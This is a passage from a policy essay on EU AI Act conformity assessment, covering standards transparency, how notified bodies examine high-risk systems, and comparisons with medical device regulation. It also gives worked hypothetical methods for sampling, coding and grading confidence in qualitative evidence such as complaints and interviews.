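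In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, though this guidance would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

Common specifications would partly address the objection about mandate, because the Commission, a public institution, would then choose between "should" and "shall". But the Commission is not a court, so Gornet and Maxwell's argument that a judge must decide whether rights have been violated would still apply.

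### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was failing to ensure an open and balanced process. It wanted JTC 21's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations made public. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Critics of the standards make a similar point.

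The letter also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail. In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies.

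The Commission conceded less on openness. The Court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that this covers only standards it has already cited. It said that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it could not identify the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

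The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Requiring this declaration would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a fair objection to restricting membership, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret. An expert could disclose that she works for a recruitment software company and still take part.

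The May 2026 risk management draft no longer lists consultation under its definition of verification. Outsiders can see the change but cannot find out who wanted it or why, so minutes would be particularly useful here.

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work and tries to include different groups. She considered transparency unresolved and asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to demand more of it. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she went further on 27 November and asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

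### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026. If a draft passes its enquiry, they can publish it without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 will then address the enquiry comments in the next version, which CEN and CENELEC say it will start preparing immediately after publication. The boards also asked for a small group of already active experts to complete the six most delayed drafts.

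A trade union might use the enquiry on the risk management draft to ask for a binding duty to consult affected people. If the draft passes and CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, even an excellent comment will not change the published version. The Commission could cite that version, and providers could rely on it while the union waits for the next one.

The union would do better to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so its drafters had to deal with the comments before the national bodies voted again. But a national body that agrees with the union about consultation may still vote in favour, because rejection would cause further delay and the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

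CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment before taking the decision, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The small drafting group must also send each text to the relevant working group for final comments before the enquiry. This comment stage is probably the best opportunity to get a stronger consultation clause into the first version of one of the six drafts. Only organisations already inside JTC 21 can comment at this stage, because CEN and CENELEC's rules prevent outsiders from seeing working documents.

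The timing of a second version is also uncertain. The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the risk management standard is due to be published. The Commission may therefore have to extend or replace the request before JTC 21 can revise the standard for citation.

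## What notified bodies examine and how they judge it

If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling a biometric system would need a notified body to assess the system. No harmonised standard on risk management exists yet, so the assessors would have to decide what counts as proof that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Notified bodies do not assess the hiring tool, because its provider carries out the assessment itself. Suppose instead that a company sells software that analyses calls to a bank and flags callers who sound angry, so that staff can pass them to a supervisor or end the call. Because the software infers emotions from voices, it is an emotion recognition system in the biometrics area of Annex III. Staff keep cutting off a man who stammers, and he complains. The notified body might see his complaint, a bank employee's note about similar calls, or the company's record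 of a meeting with an association for people who stammer.

### What the company must hand over

Under Annex VII, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the notified body checks the company's quality management system against Article 17 and the software's technical documentation against Section 2. The company may choose any notified body, but it must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another.

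For the first part, the company must submit documents on everything in Article 17, including risk management, post-market monitoring and communication with customers and other interested parties. The assessor can therefore read how the company plans to handle callers' complaints before it receives any.

For the second part, the company submits the file described in Annex IV of the Act. The file includes a description of the risk management system, the foreseeable sources of risk to fundamental rights, signed test reports and the monitoring plan. Annex IV does not mention consultation, so the company could summarize its meeting with the association in one sentence and leave out the notes.

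The amended Article 11(1) lets smaller companies submit less detail, using a simplified form that the Commission will design and notified bodies must accept. If the form does not require companies to explain how they identified their risks, assessors will find it harder to see whether they spoke to anyone.

The table shows where an assessor could ask for qualitative evidence.

| Stage (point of Annex VII) | What an assessor could ask for | Must the provider supply it? |
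|---|---|---|
| Quality management application (3.1) | Procedures for complaints, deployers' reports and consultation | Yes, if they are part of the system that Article 17 requires; the annex does not list individual complaints |
| Technical documentation (4.2) | Consultation records behind the risk analysis; reports of usability studies | Only what Annex IV covers, such as test reports and the description of risk management |
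| Further evidence (4.4) | Interview notes, deployers' reports or complaint files | Yes, if the body requires them to assess conformity with Section 2 |
| Changes to the system (4.7) | The complaints or reports that led to the change | The provider must announce the change; the annex does not expressly require its reasons |
| Surveillance (5.2 and 5.3) | Complaints and deployers' reports received since certification | Yes, if they are "necessary information" |

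### The power to demand more

Point 4.4 is the most useful of these provisions for qualitative evidence. It lets the notified body require the provider to "supply further evidence or carry out further tests". Because the annex mentions evidence separately from tests, "evidence" is most naturally read as including more than test results. For example, if the file identifies no risk to people with speech impairments, the notified body can ask how the provider looked for such risks and demand any notes it kept.

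If the company consulted nobody, the assessor can make it show that it identified the foreseeable risks, as Article 9 requires. The company could do this with interviews, but it could instead offer a test on recordings of people who stammer. The assessor would have little basis for insisting on interviews, since Section 2 does not require them.

A company that refuses to cooperate will probably not get its certificate. The notified body must give detailed reasons for a refusal and report it to its notifying authority and to the other notified bodies, so the company cannot hide the refusal if it applies elsewhere. The company can appeal. It can also be fined under Article 99(5) for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a notified body's request. A company that held 30 interviews and handed over only the five most favourable would risk such a fine if the assessor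 had asked for all of them.

Complaints can also help an assessor decide where to look. Where relevant, the notified body must have full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs. After reading the man's complaint, an assessor could search the training recordings for stammered speech. If there were none, that would be evidence that the data were not sufficiently representative, and the company might have to retrain the software before applying again.

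A notified body can get access to the trained model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

The Act also requires assessors to avoid unnecessary burdens and take account of the provider's size, while still applying the rigour that compliance requires. Article 31(5) bars them from consultancy that might compromise their independence. For example, an assessor may tell a provider that it has not shown how it identified the people at risk, but should not design the provider's interviews.

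### After the certificate

When the notified body first assesses a new system, there are no complaints from ordinary use, though trials or an earlier version may have produced some. Most complaints and deployers' reports will reach the assessor later, during surveillance or when the company wants to renew its certificate. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and an extension requires a reassessment.

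During surveillance, the notified body can visit the places where the company designs, develops and tests its systems. It must also carry out periodic audits, but the annex sets no frequency for them. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

The notified body also reviews changes to the company's software. If the company wants to retrain the model after hearing from callers who stammer, it must tell the body first. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The hiring tool's provider makes this decision itself.

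Until 2026, product makers on the Annex I route had to follow only the parts of Annex VII that concern the technical file. The amended Article 43(3) also requires the quality management assessment and surveillance. When the maker of a diagnostic device uses a notified body, assessors can therefore now trace complaints through the maker's procedures under the AI Act as well as under medical device law.

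The man who stammers has no part in the assessment, but he can find out who certified the software. Companies must enter the notified body's name and a copy of the certificate in the EU database, most of which is public. He can write to the notified body, though the Act does not oblige it to answer and professional secrecy limits what it can tell him. When police will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority assesses it, and may already hold complaints about similar systems.

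### Interviews and observation in ordinary audits

Assessors of management systems already rely on what people tell them. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires auditors to interview people, observe processes and activities, and review documents and records. ISO 19011, the general guidance on auditing, lists similar methods. It advises auditors to accept only information they can verify to some degree, and to judge how far to rely on it when verification is weak.

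An auditor at the voice software company might ask a support worker what she does when a caller complains about being cut off. He could then watch her record a complaint and trace several older ones through the files. If she says she sends such complaints to the engineers but the engineers have received none, he has found a fault without using performance scores.

However, the people auditors interview usually work for the company. The support worker can explain how she files a complaint, but she doesn't know what it is like for a caller when a bank hangs up on them because they stammer. The list of methods doesn't rule out speaking to callers, since auditors may use other methods and sources. Auditors would need consent, and the duty of confidentiality would limit what they could reveal about the software.

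Sampling can also miss a problem. Suppose the company has 400 complaints, and its staff have misfiled 20 about speech impairments as billing disputes. An auditor who reads 20 complaints at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the misfiled ones. Searching all 400 for "stammer", "stutter" and "speech" would probably work better, but the auditor would search for those words only if someone had suggested the problem.

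### When the procedure works and the product does not

An auditor can confirm that the company recorded every complaint within two days, graded its severity and had a manager sign the decision. These checks don't establish whether it is acceptable for the software to cause people who stammer to be cut off, because the manager may have followed the procedure perfectly and still graded the harm as trivial.

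Annex VII requires the notified body to judge both procedure and substance. Checking the quality management system is largely procedural, but Article 9(5) also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It is easiest to confirm that the company set criteria and applied them, but the assessor should at least check whether the company's reasons fit the evidence in its own files. For example, the company would find it hard to justify grading a harm as trivial if several callers had reported losing access to their money.

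The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) affair shows that a notified body can assess a manufacturer's quality system for years without discovering that the product breaks the rules. PIP, a French company, made breast implants with industrial silicone that the rules did not allow. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for PIP's quality system, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

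In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the medical device directive then in force placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judgment does not interpret the AI Act, though its reasoning would fit Annex VII well. On that reasoning, a notified body might have to look into the software if it received a detailed letter from the stammering association, but probably not if it received only a vague expression of unease.

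### Expertise in AI and in rights

Article 31(11) requires notified bodies to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, of data, and of the requirements in Section 2. It does not mention fundamental rights. Article 28(7) requires the authorities that designate notified bodies to have staff with the necessary expertise in fields such as "information technologies, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights".

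The authority may therefore understand discrimination better than the assessors it supervises. The difference is limited, because Section 2 covers risks to fundamental rights, so a notified body that knew nothing about them would not meet Article 31(11). The authority's duty also applies only "where applicable, for their function". But because Article 31(11) does not name fundamental rights, a candidate body could more easily present a general lawyer as sufficient.

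Medical device law is more specific, requiring notified bodies to have staff with clinical expertise who can judge a manufacturer's clinical evaluation and recognise when they need a specialist. The AI Act could have required equivalent expertise in rights, such as that of a discrimination lawyer. Neither article requires staff who can judge an interview study. An assessor without that training might accept three informal conversations as a consultation, or dismiss a careful study of 30 interviews as anecdotal.

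The new Annex XIV classifies notified bodies by what they can assess. It has 11 codes for products, three for biometric systems and eight for technologies, from systems built on expert rules to agentic AI. A body can use these codes to prove that it is competent in audio data and emotion recognition, but no code covers competence in the rights of callers.

There is also no code for hiring, schooling or welfare systems. If the Commission moved the hiring tool to the notified-body route under Article 43(6), it would probably have to add a code, which it has the power to do. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competences of notified bodies, and could use them to ask for expertise in rights and qualitative methods.

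### How many bodies are ready

*Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a certification company becomes a notified body only after an authority verifies and designates it, then officially informs the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months otherwise.

It is uncertain how many bodies have completed these steps. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes it as the first officially authorised organisation. But accreditation is only evidence of competence that can support a designation, and neither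 account reports that a member state has notified DEKRA under the Act. The authoritative source is the list of notified bodies that the Commission must publish and keep up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*.

The medical device sector raised concerns about assessment capacity early. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, had warned that a shortage of organisations to assess AI devices could hinder the Act. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper on AI medical devices, said the ordinary process for designating notified bodies could be too slow and complicated, and suggested building on the existing designations for medical software.

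The EU has had a shortage of notified bodies before. Brennan (2019) reported in *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR* that the first designation under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, came less than three years before that regulation took effect. Experts were already warning of a shortfall. Legislators later extended the transition periods for both diagnostics and other medical devices, partly because there were too few notified bodies.

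The 2026 amendment introduces two measures. The first lets a body that wants designation under both the AI Act and an Annex I, Section A law submit a single application and undergo a single assessment, provided that the sector law offers such a procedure. Bodies already designated under the sector law can also use this procedure. A body designated under several of these laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

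Second, existing product bodies may assess AI systems before they are designated under the Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. This is 18 months after the amendment took effect, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* dates to 27 July 2026. They may do this only if their authority has already assessed their independence, competence and AI expertise as part of their existing designation. In 2019, no authority could have checked whether a body understood requirements adopted in 2024, so a body designated then meets this condition only if its authority has reassessed it since.

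The article and Recital 18 also differ over what happens in January 2028. The article sets a deadline for applying but does not say that the temporary power then ends, whereas the recital describes a power that lasts for 18 months. If the recital were followed, a body still waiting for its designation would lose the power six months before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices, just when manufacturers are likely to need it most. The article should prevail because a recital cannot override it, but the Commission should confirm this before manufacturers have to choose an assessor.

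While the amendment was still a proposal, BSI (2026), which runs a notified body, warned that reusing old documents must not override the AI Act's requirements. It pointed out that checking a body against Article 31 leaves out the duty in Annex VII to carry out tests. BSI is right that a body unable to test voice software would have to rely heavily on the company's account, although an established body has an interest in keeping the entry requirements high for its competitors.

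### How medical assessors rank evidence

Notified bodies have their longest experience of weighing complaints against tests in the medical device sector. In 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the member states' authorities, published the guidance MDCG 2020-6. Its appendix suggests ranking evidence from 1, the strongest, to 12.

| Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | High-quality clinical investigations, first those without gaps, then those with some |
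| 3 | High-quality registries and similar data collection |
| 4 | Studies with possible flaws in their methods but usable figures |
| 5 | Data from an equivalent device |
| 6 | The state of the art, including data on similar devices |
| 7 | Complaints and incident reports |
| 8 | Surveys and other data that the manufacturer actively collects after sale |
| 9 | Individual case reports |
| 10 | Compliance with the non-clinical parts of common specifications |
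| 11 | Simulated use, including tests with health professionals, and tests on animals or cadavers |
| 12 | Bench tests and compliance with standards |

Complaints rank five places above bench tests because they concern what happened to real patients and so count as clinical data, whereas bench tests show only how a device behaves in a laboratory. But under the guidance, complaints, surveys and case reports are not generally high-quality sources, and complaints and surveys are useful mainly for spotting problems. Implants and other devices in the highest risk class normally need evidence of at least rank 4, unless the technology is well established, so the manufacturer of a new kind of heart valve could not rely on a few complaints.

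The guidance also covers only devices that already had a CE mark under the older directives and now need enough clinical evidence to meet the 2017 regulation. These devices have been in use for years, so complaints about them exist. The ranking is a suggestion and does not bind assessors under the AI Act.

The medical ranking should not be applied unchanged to the voice software. Its basic insight still applies, because a high score on recorded speech is much like a bench test, and a caller's complaint is evidence of what happened when a bank used the software. But simulated use ranks near the bottom, and for a system that nobody has used yet, watching people who stammer make practice calls could reveal more than any other available evidence.

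### How users' experience reaches the medical file

Medical device makers regularly collect observations before they sell a device. Under the international usability standard IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer asks intended users to perform tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, and observers record what goes wrong. The standard recommends using both what the observers saw and what the users said about it to find the cause of each mistake. The manufacturer then uses the results in its risk management. An assessor can read, for example, that four out of 15 nurses chose the wrong dose and that three of those four had misread the same symbol.

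Small studies like this are good at finding common problems. If a problem affects one user in ten, a study with 15 randomly chosen users has a 79% chance of including at least one person affected. But only about 1% of adults stammer, so a study of the voice software with 15 randomly chosen callers would have a 14% chance of including anyone who does. An assessor should ask how the company chose its participants before relying on a study that found no problems.

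Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer's monitoring plan must cover user complaints and feedback, less serious incidents, and public information about similar devices. The manufacturer must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk, so complaints that each look minor can together lead to a report. Makers of devices above the lowest risk class summarise their findings in periodic safety reports. For implants and devices in the highest class, the notified body must review the report and record its own evaluation.

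The AI Act has no equivalent of the periodic safety report. The voice software company analyses its own monitoring data, and its notified body sees the complaints only if it asks for them during surveillance or if they come up when it reviews a change or renewal. A notified body could close much of this gap by asking at every audit for all complaints and deployers' reports received since the previous audit, with the company's decision on each.

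Time pressure may discourage assessors from asking for consultation records. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026) cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies took more than 13 months to issue a product certificate under the Medical Devices Regulation. The release attributes most of that time to questions sent to manufacturers and the wait for answers, but it comes from a company selling software to speed up these reviews, so its explanation is not neutral. It also reports that from February 2027 new rules will limit how long medical device assessments can take and how often a body may pause the clock. An assessor who discovers in the sixth month that nobody interviewed any patients may then be reluctant to start again. Asking for the records at the beginning would avoid this problem.

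### Missing reports and uneven assessors

Even in medicine, most problems have gone unreported. In 1986 the United States General Accounting Office, the federal auditor, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the national regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were even less likely to be reported. The figure is a poor guide to the present rate because it predates the law that made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries. It does show that hospital staff can recognise a fault and still not report it to the regulator.

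The text of a report can also contradict its category. Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched the FDA's database for reports whose text indicated that a patient had died. They estimated that the manufacturer or other reporter had filed nearly a quarter of these under another category, such as injury or malfunction. A count by category would miss those deaths. Complaints to an AI company could be misfiled in the same way, so an assessor should read some of the original letters as well as the monthly totals.

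Notified bodies have also differed in how strictly they assess. In 2012 undercover journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and approached several notified bodies. One in Slovakia indicated that it would approve the design. The investigation shows that weak assessors existed, but not how common they were. The 2017 regulation has since tightened the rules, and experts from the Commission and other member states now help to assess each candidate body. The AI Act leaves that assessment to the national authority, although the Commission and other member states may object afterwards.

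Variation between notified bodies matters because providers choose and pay their assessor. If one body routinely asks for consultation records and another never does, a company that has consulted nobody has a reason to prefer the second. The Act requires notified bodies to coordinate and to share information on negative results, which would show them each other's refusals but not whether any of them is too lenient. A common list of questions would help, and the coordination group could draw one up without a change in the law.

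### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A broken pacemaker lead or an infected wound is usually recognisable as harm. A doctor examines the patient, records what happened and can often examine the device too. No such examination takes place when software flags the voice of a man who stammers and a bank employee then hangs up on him. He may not know about the flag, and the employee may honestly remember him as rude. Even with all the facts, deciding whether the bank discriminated against him requires a legal judgement.

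Medical complaints also come through people with a professional duty to the patient. The bank's staff have no similar duty to callers, so an empty complaints file is much less reassuring here than for a pacemaker.

Medical harm can also be visible only across a group. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared their readings with blood tests in American hospitals. In their main group of patients, when the oximeter showed an apparently safe 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. No individual patient could have noticed this difference, and a nurse who saw a normal reading had no reason to complain about the device.

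### Trial assessments

As of early October 2026, no certification body appears to have published a trial assessment of a high-risk AI system against Section 2. Such trials would be the best way to learn how these bodies treat qualitative evidence about AI. DEKRA's announcement lists the systems it may assess but does not describe a trial.

Even a small trial could be useful. The organisers could send several notified bodies the same technical file for the voice software. The file would include a clear record of interviews in which people who stammer describe being cut off, but its risk analysis would ignore those interviews. The organisers could then record how many bodies noticed the omission, what further evidence each demanded, and whether any issued a certificate anyway.

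## Turning interviews, observations and complaints into checkable records

Interview transcripts alone may not show an assessor whether the provider spoke to the right people or drew a fair conclusion from what they said. To check that, the assessor also needs a record of how the provider chose the interviewees and interpreted their answers. Social scientists have long kept such records, but AI assessment has few settled methods. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls the design of models for assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act. He explains that the FRIA builds on human rights impact assessments, which companies use in many fields, but that there is little experience of applying them to AI.

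In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a city builds and uses a system that flags benefit claims as possibly wrong. The city is therefore both provider and deployer, as Amsterdam was with Smart Check. A clerk approves or refuses each claim. In one year the city decides 10,000 claims and receives 60 complaints. Some claimants write that nobody at the counter could tell them why the city had refused their claim.

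### A question and a sampling plan

The city should write down its question before anyone analyses the complaints. Otherwise, it can read the complaints first and pick the question with the most comfortable answer. A suitable question would be whether staff refuse claims without being able to explain why, how often this happens and how it affects the claimants. To learn how often it happens, the city will need to check a random sample of decisions as well as using complaints and interviews.

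A sampling plan sets out whom the city will approach, how it will find them and how many it needs. The number depends on the claim the city wants to make. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Glenton, Carlsen and colleagues, 2018) is part of a series by health researchers on how far to trust qualitative findings. It explains that one in-depth interview can be enough to show that an experience is possible, and three can be enough to show that people experience the same thing very differently. Learning which experiences many people share takes more interviews, though a very large number can leave researchers without time to analyse each one properly.

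Small random samples easily miss a problem. Suppose that 5% of claimants share a bank account with a relative, and the system counts the relative's money as theirs. If the city interviews 20 randomly chosen claimants, the chance that none of them is affected is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has a 64% chance of speaking to at least one affected person. It would need 59 interviews to raise that chance to 95%.

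Even these figures hold only if everyone affected would mention the problem. A claimant may not know that the shared account matters, or may not want to discuss her family's money with an official. If only half of those affected would mention it, the chance of hearing about it in 20 interviews falls to 40%.

Purposive sampling, in which researchers seek out people who are likely to be affected, can find the problem sooner. The city could ask a local advice centre to put it in touch with people whose claims it has refused. If one in four of them shares an account, 11 interviews are enough for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. But the city can't conclude that a quarter of all claimants have the problem, because it recruited them from a place where such people gather.

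Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point when they hear nothing new. Glenton and colleagues warn that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell when a study has reached that point. A provider that cites saturation as its reason for stopping should at least record how many of its last interviews added nothing new and whether it had spoken to every group in its plan. A city that interviews ten claimants fluent in the local language may stop hearing anything new and still know nothing about claimants who need an interpreter.

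### A coding guide

Coding means attaching agreed labels to pieces of text so that people can find and compare them. The city wants to label each complaint that describes a "refusal that staff could not explain". It needs a written guide to when the label applies, because some letters are hard to classify. For example, one claimant received a reason but thought it was wrong, and another never asked for one.

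| Part of the guide | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Definition | The city refused the claim, the claimant asked why, and staff gave no reason specific to the claim |
| Count it | "The lady said the computer had flagged me and she couldn't see more than that" |
| Don't count it | Staff gave a specific reason and the claimant disputes it; the claimant did not ask |
| Unclear cases | If the letter does not say whether the claimant asked, code "no" and mark it for follow-up |

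The city should try the guide on a few older complaints before using it on these 60, because a rule that seems sensible may not fit what people write. If it changes a definition later, it should date the change and recode everything it has already coded. Otherwise, an assessor could suspect that the city narrowed the definition after seeing an embarrassing total.

The guide should also include a column for anything unexpected that might have harmed the claimant. Coders who may only answer "yes" or "no" cannot record a remark that the refusal letter arrived after the deadline for appeal. The extra column adds little work, and the city can turn repeated remarks into new codes.

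### Two coders and what their agreement means

Two people now code the 60 complaints separately, without seeing each other's answers. Ideally, neither helped build the system.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | 24 | 36 | 60 |

The two coders agree on 50 of the 60 complaints, or 83%. Part of that agreement could be luck. Coder A said yes to 43% of the complaints and coder B to 40%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 17% (0.43 × 0.40) and no to 34% (0.57 × 0.60), so they would agree on about 51% by chance.

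Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. The coders exceeded chance by 32 percentage points (83 minus 51) out of a possible 49 (100 minus 51), so kappa is about 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its boundaries are arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 60 complaints, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.85.

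A provider that reports only the percentage of complaints on which its coders agree can make weak coding look good. Suppose two coders check 60 complaints for something rare. Both say yes to one complaint and no to 54. Of the other five, the first coder alone says yes to three and the second alone says yes to two. They agree on 92% of the complaints, but kappa is only 0.24, because two people who nearly always answer no will agree most of the time whatever they read.

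Kappa is mainly a test of whether the guide is clear enough for someone else to apply. The city cannot use it to establish whether the colleagues' judgments are right. Two colleagues from the same office may agree perfectly because both overlooked that staff answered a claimant in a language she didn't understand.

Disagreements like these ten are often more useful than the score. The coders might find that in seven of them, staff had told the claimant only that the "file was incomplete". The city could add a rule to the guide that this counts as an explanation only if staff named the missing document. It should then test the new guide on other complaints, because 100% agreement on the same 60 letters, reached after the coders discussed and settled the ten cases, would not show that they can apply the guide consistently to new ones.

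Until it runs that test, the city can report that at least 20 complaints describe an unexplained refusal and that ten more are in dispute.

### Why twenty complaints do not mean 0.2%

Twenty complaints in 10,000 decisions is a complaint rate of 0.2%, or 0.3% if all ten disputed complaints are counted. The complaint rate would equal the rate of unexplained refusals only if everyone who received one complained, but a manager could easily record 0.2% in the risk file as the probability of the problem.

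Researchers guard against this by comparing sources that have different weaknesses, which they call triangulation. Here the city picks 200 of the 10,000 decisions at random and asks the clerk responsible for each refusal to explain it from the file. The clerks cannot explain six of the refusals, or 3% of the sample. That implies about 300 such refusals among the 10,000 decisions, or about 15 for every complaint.

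The 3% is uncertain because another 200 files might have contained three cases or ten. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the exact binomial method, runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. If the city repeated the check many times, at least 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. This interval corresponds to roughly 110 to 640 cases a year, or about six to 32 for each complaint. Even 110 cases a year is more than five times the figure the manager wanted to use.

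Checking 800 files would narrow the interval to roughly 2% to 4.5% if the rate was again 3%. Whether that is worth the work depends on the decision the city has to make. If it would change its procedure whether the rate was 1% or 6%, it doesn't need to check more files.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. If the city refused 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, 300 unexplained refusals are 3% of all decisions but 15% of refusals. The city should record both figures, since a claimant it has just refused would care about the second.

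The two sources also measure slightly different things. A clerk who has the file and a week to answer may find a reason that nobody could give at the counter, so the check could miss some of what claimants complain about. The one-in-15 ratio is therefore a rough guide to how much the complaints leave out, and the city shouldn't estimate next year's total by multiplying complaints by 15.

### Looking for cases that do not fit

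Five of the 20 people interviewed through the advice centre describe an unexplained refusal, and all five share a bank account with a relative. The interviews suggest, but do not establish, that the system flags people with shared accounts and that clerks then refuse them without knowing why.

Colvin, Garside and colleagues (2018), in the same series on qualitative findings, advise researchers to look actively for data that complicate or challenge a finding. They describe three kinds: data that contradict the finding, data too vague to show whether they support it, and data that another theory would explain equally well.

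The city goes back to the six unexplained refusals in its random check. Four of the claimants shared an account and two did not, so shared accounts cannot explain all six. Five of the refusals came from one office, where half of the clerks are new. Perhaps the new clerks don't know how to look up the reasons. The city should also check how many other claimants who share an account got their benefits without delay. If most did, the problem must depend on something else as well.

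The record should include these contrary cases. They change the finding from "shared accounts cause unexplained refusals" to "clerks cannot explain why they refuse some claims; shared accounts and lack of training may both contribute". The revised finding is less striking, but an engineer and a training manager can each act on it.

Colvin and colleagues also warn against the opposite fault, making a finding so vague that it fits all the data. For example, the statement that claimants' experiences of the system vary is too vague to contradict or act on.

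### How much confidence a finding deserves

The city now has to say how far it trusts its findings. The best-developed method for this is GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research), which comes from health research. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018) define confidence as the extent to which a finding reasonably represents what it describes. Users judge each finding on four components, which the table applies to the city's findings.

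| Component | What users ask | The city's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Did the design or conduct of the research weaken the finding? | Moderate: city employees interviewed claimants about city employees |
| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data clearly and convincingly? | Minor, now that the city has dropped its claim of a single cause |
| Adequacy of data | Are the data rich and plentiful enough for this finding? | Minor for the refusals; serious for the role of shared accounts, which rests on nine cases |
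| Relevance | Do the data fit the people, place and period in the question? | Minor: a third of the complaints predate an update to the system |

Munthe-Kaas, Bohren and colleagues (2018) discuss the same concern about interviewers in studies of childbirth where the researchers also provided the care. They thought this hardly affected the finding that women preferred female practitioners, but that it mattered more when women described rough treatment, because a patient may hold back when the interviewer works on the ward. Since the same weakness can damage one finding and barely affect another, they ask for a written explanation instead of a tick in a box.

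Relevance depends on how the city framed its question. Noyes, Booth and colleagues (2018) advise researchers to specify early which people, setting and period they are asking about, so that they can later compare the data with that context. If the city had borrowed interviews from a neighbouring city whose clerks see the reasons for each flag, it should have seriously doubted that they applied here.

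To combine the four judgements, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) have users start every finding at high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low as concerns accumulate. A serious concern about one component normally lowers the rating by at least one level, and several smaller concerns together may lower it by one. They recommend that at least two people discuss each rating, and they advise against scoring the components because numbers would make the judgements look more precise than they are. By these rules, the city could have moderate confidence that staff refuse claims they cannot explain, and low confidence that shared accounts are part of the cause.

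Low confidence in a finding does not mean that the problem is rare. One of Lewin and colleagues' examples is the finding that staff restrained women during childbirth with bed restraints and mouth gags. Confidence was very low because the finding came from two studies with little detail, but it stayed in the summary table. They stress that thin data may only mean that few people have studied something. A provider that deleted every low-confidence risk from its file would remove the ones it most needs to investigate.

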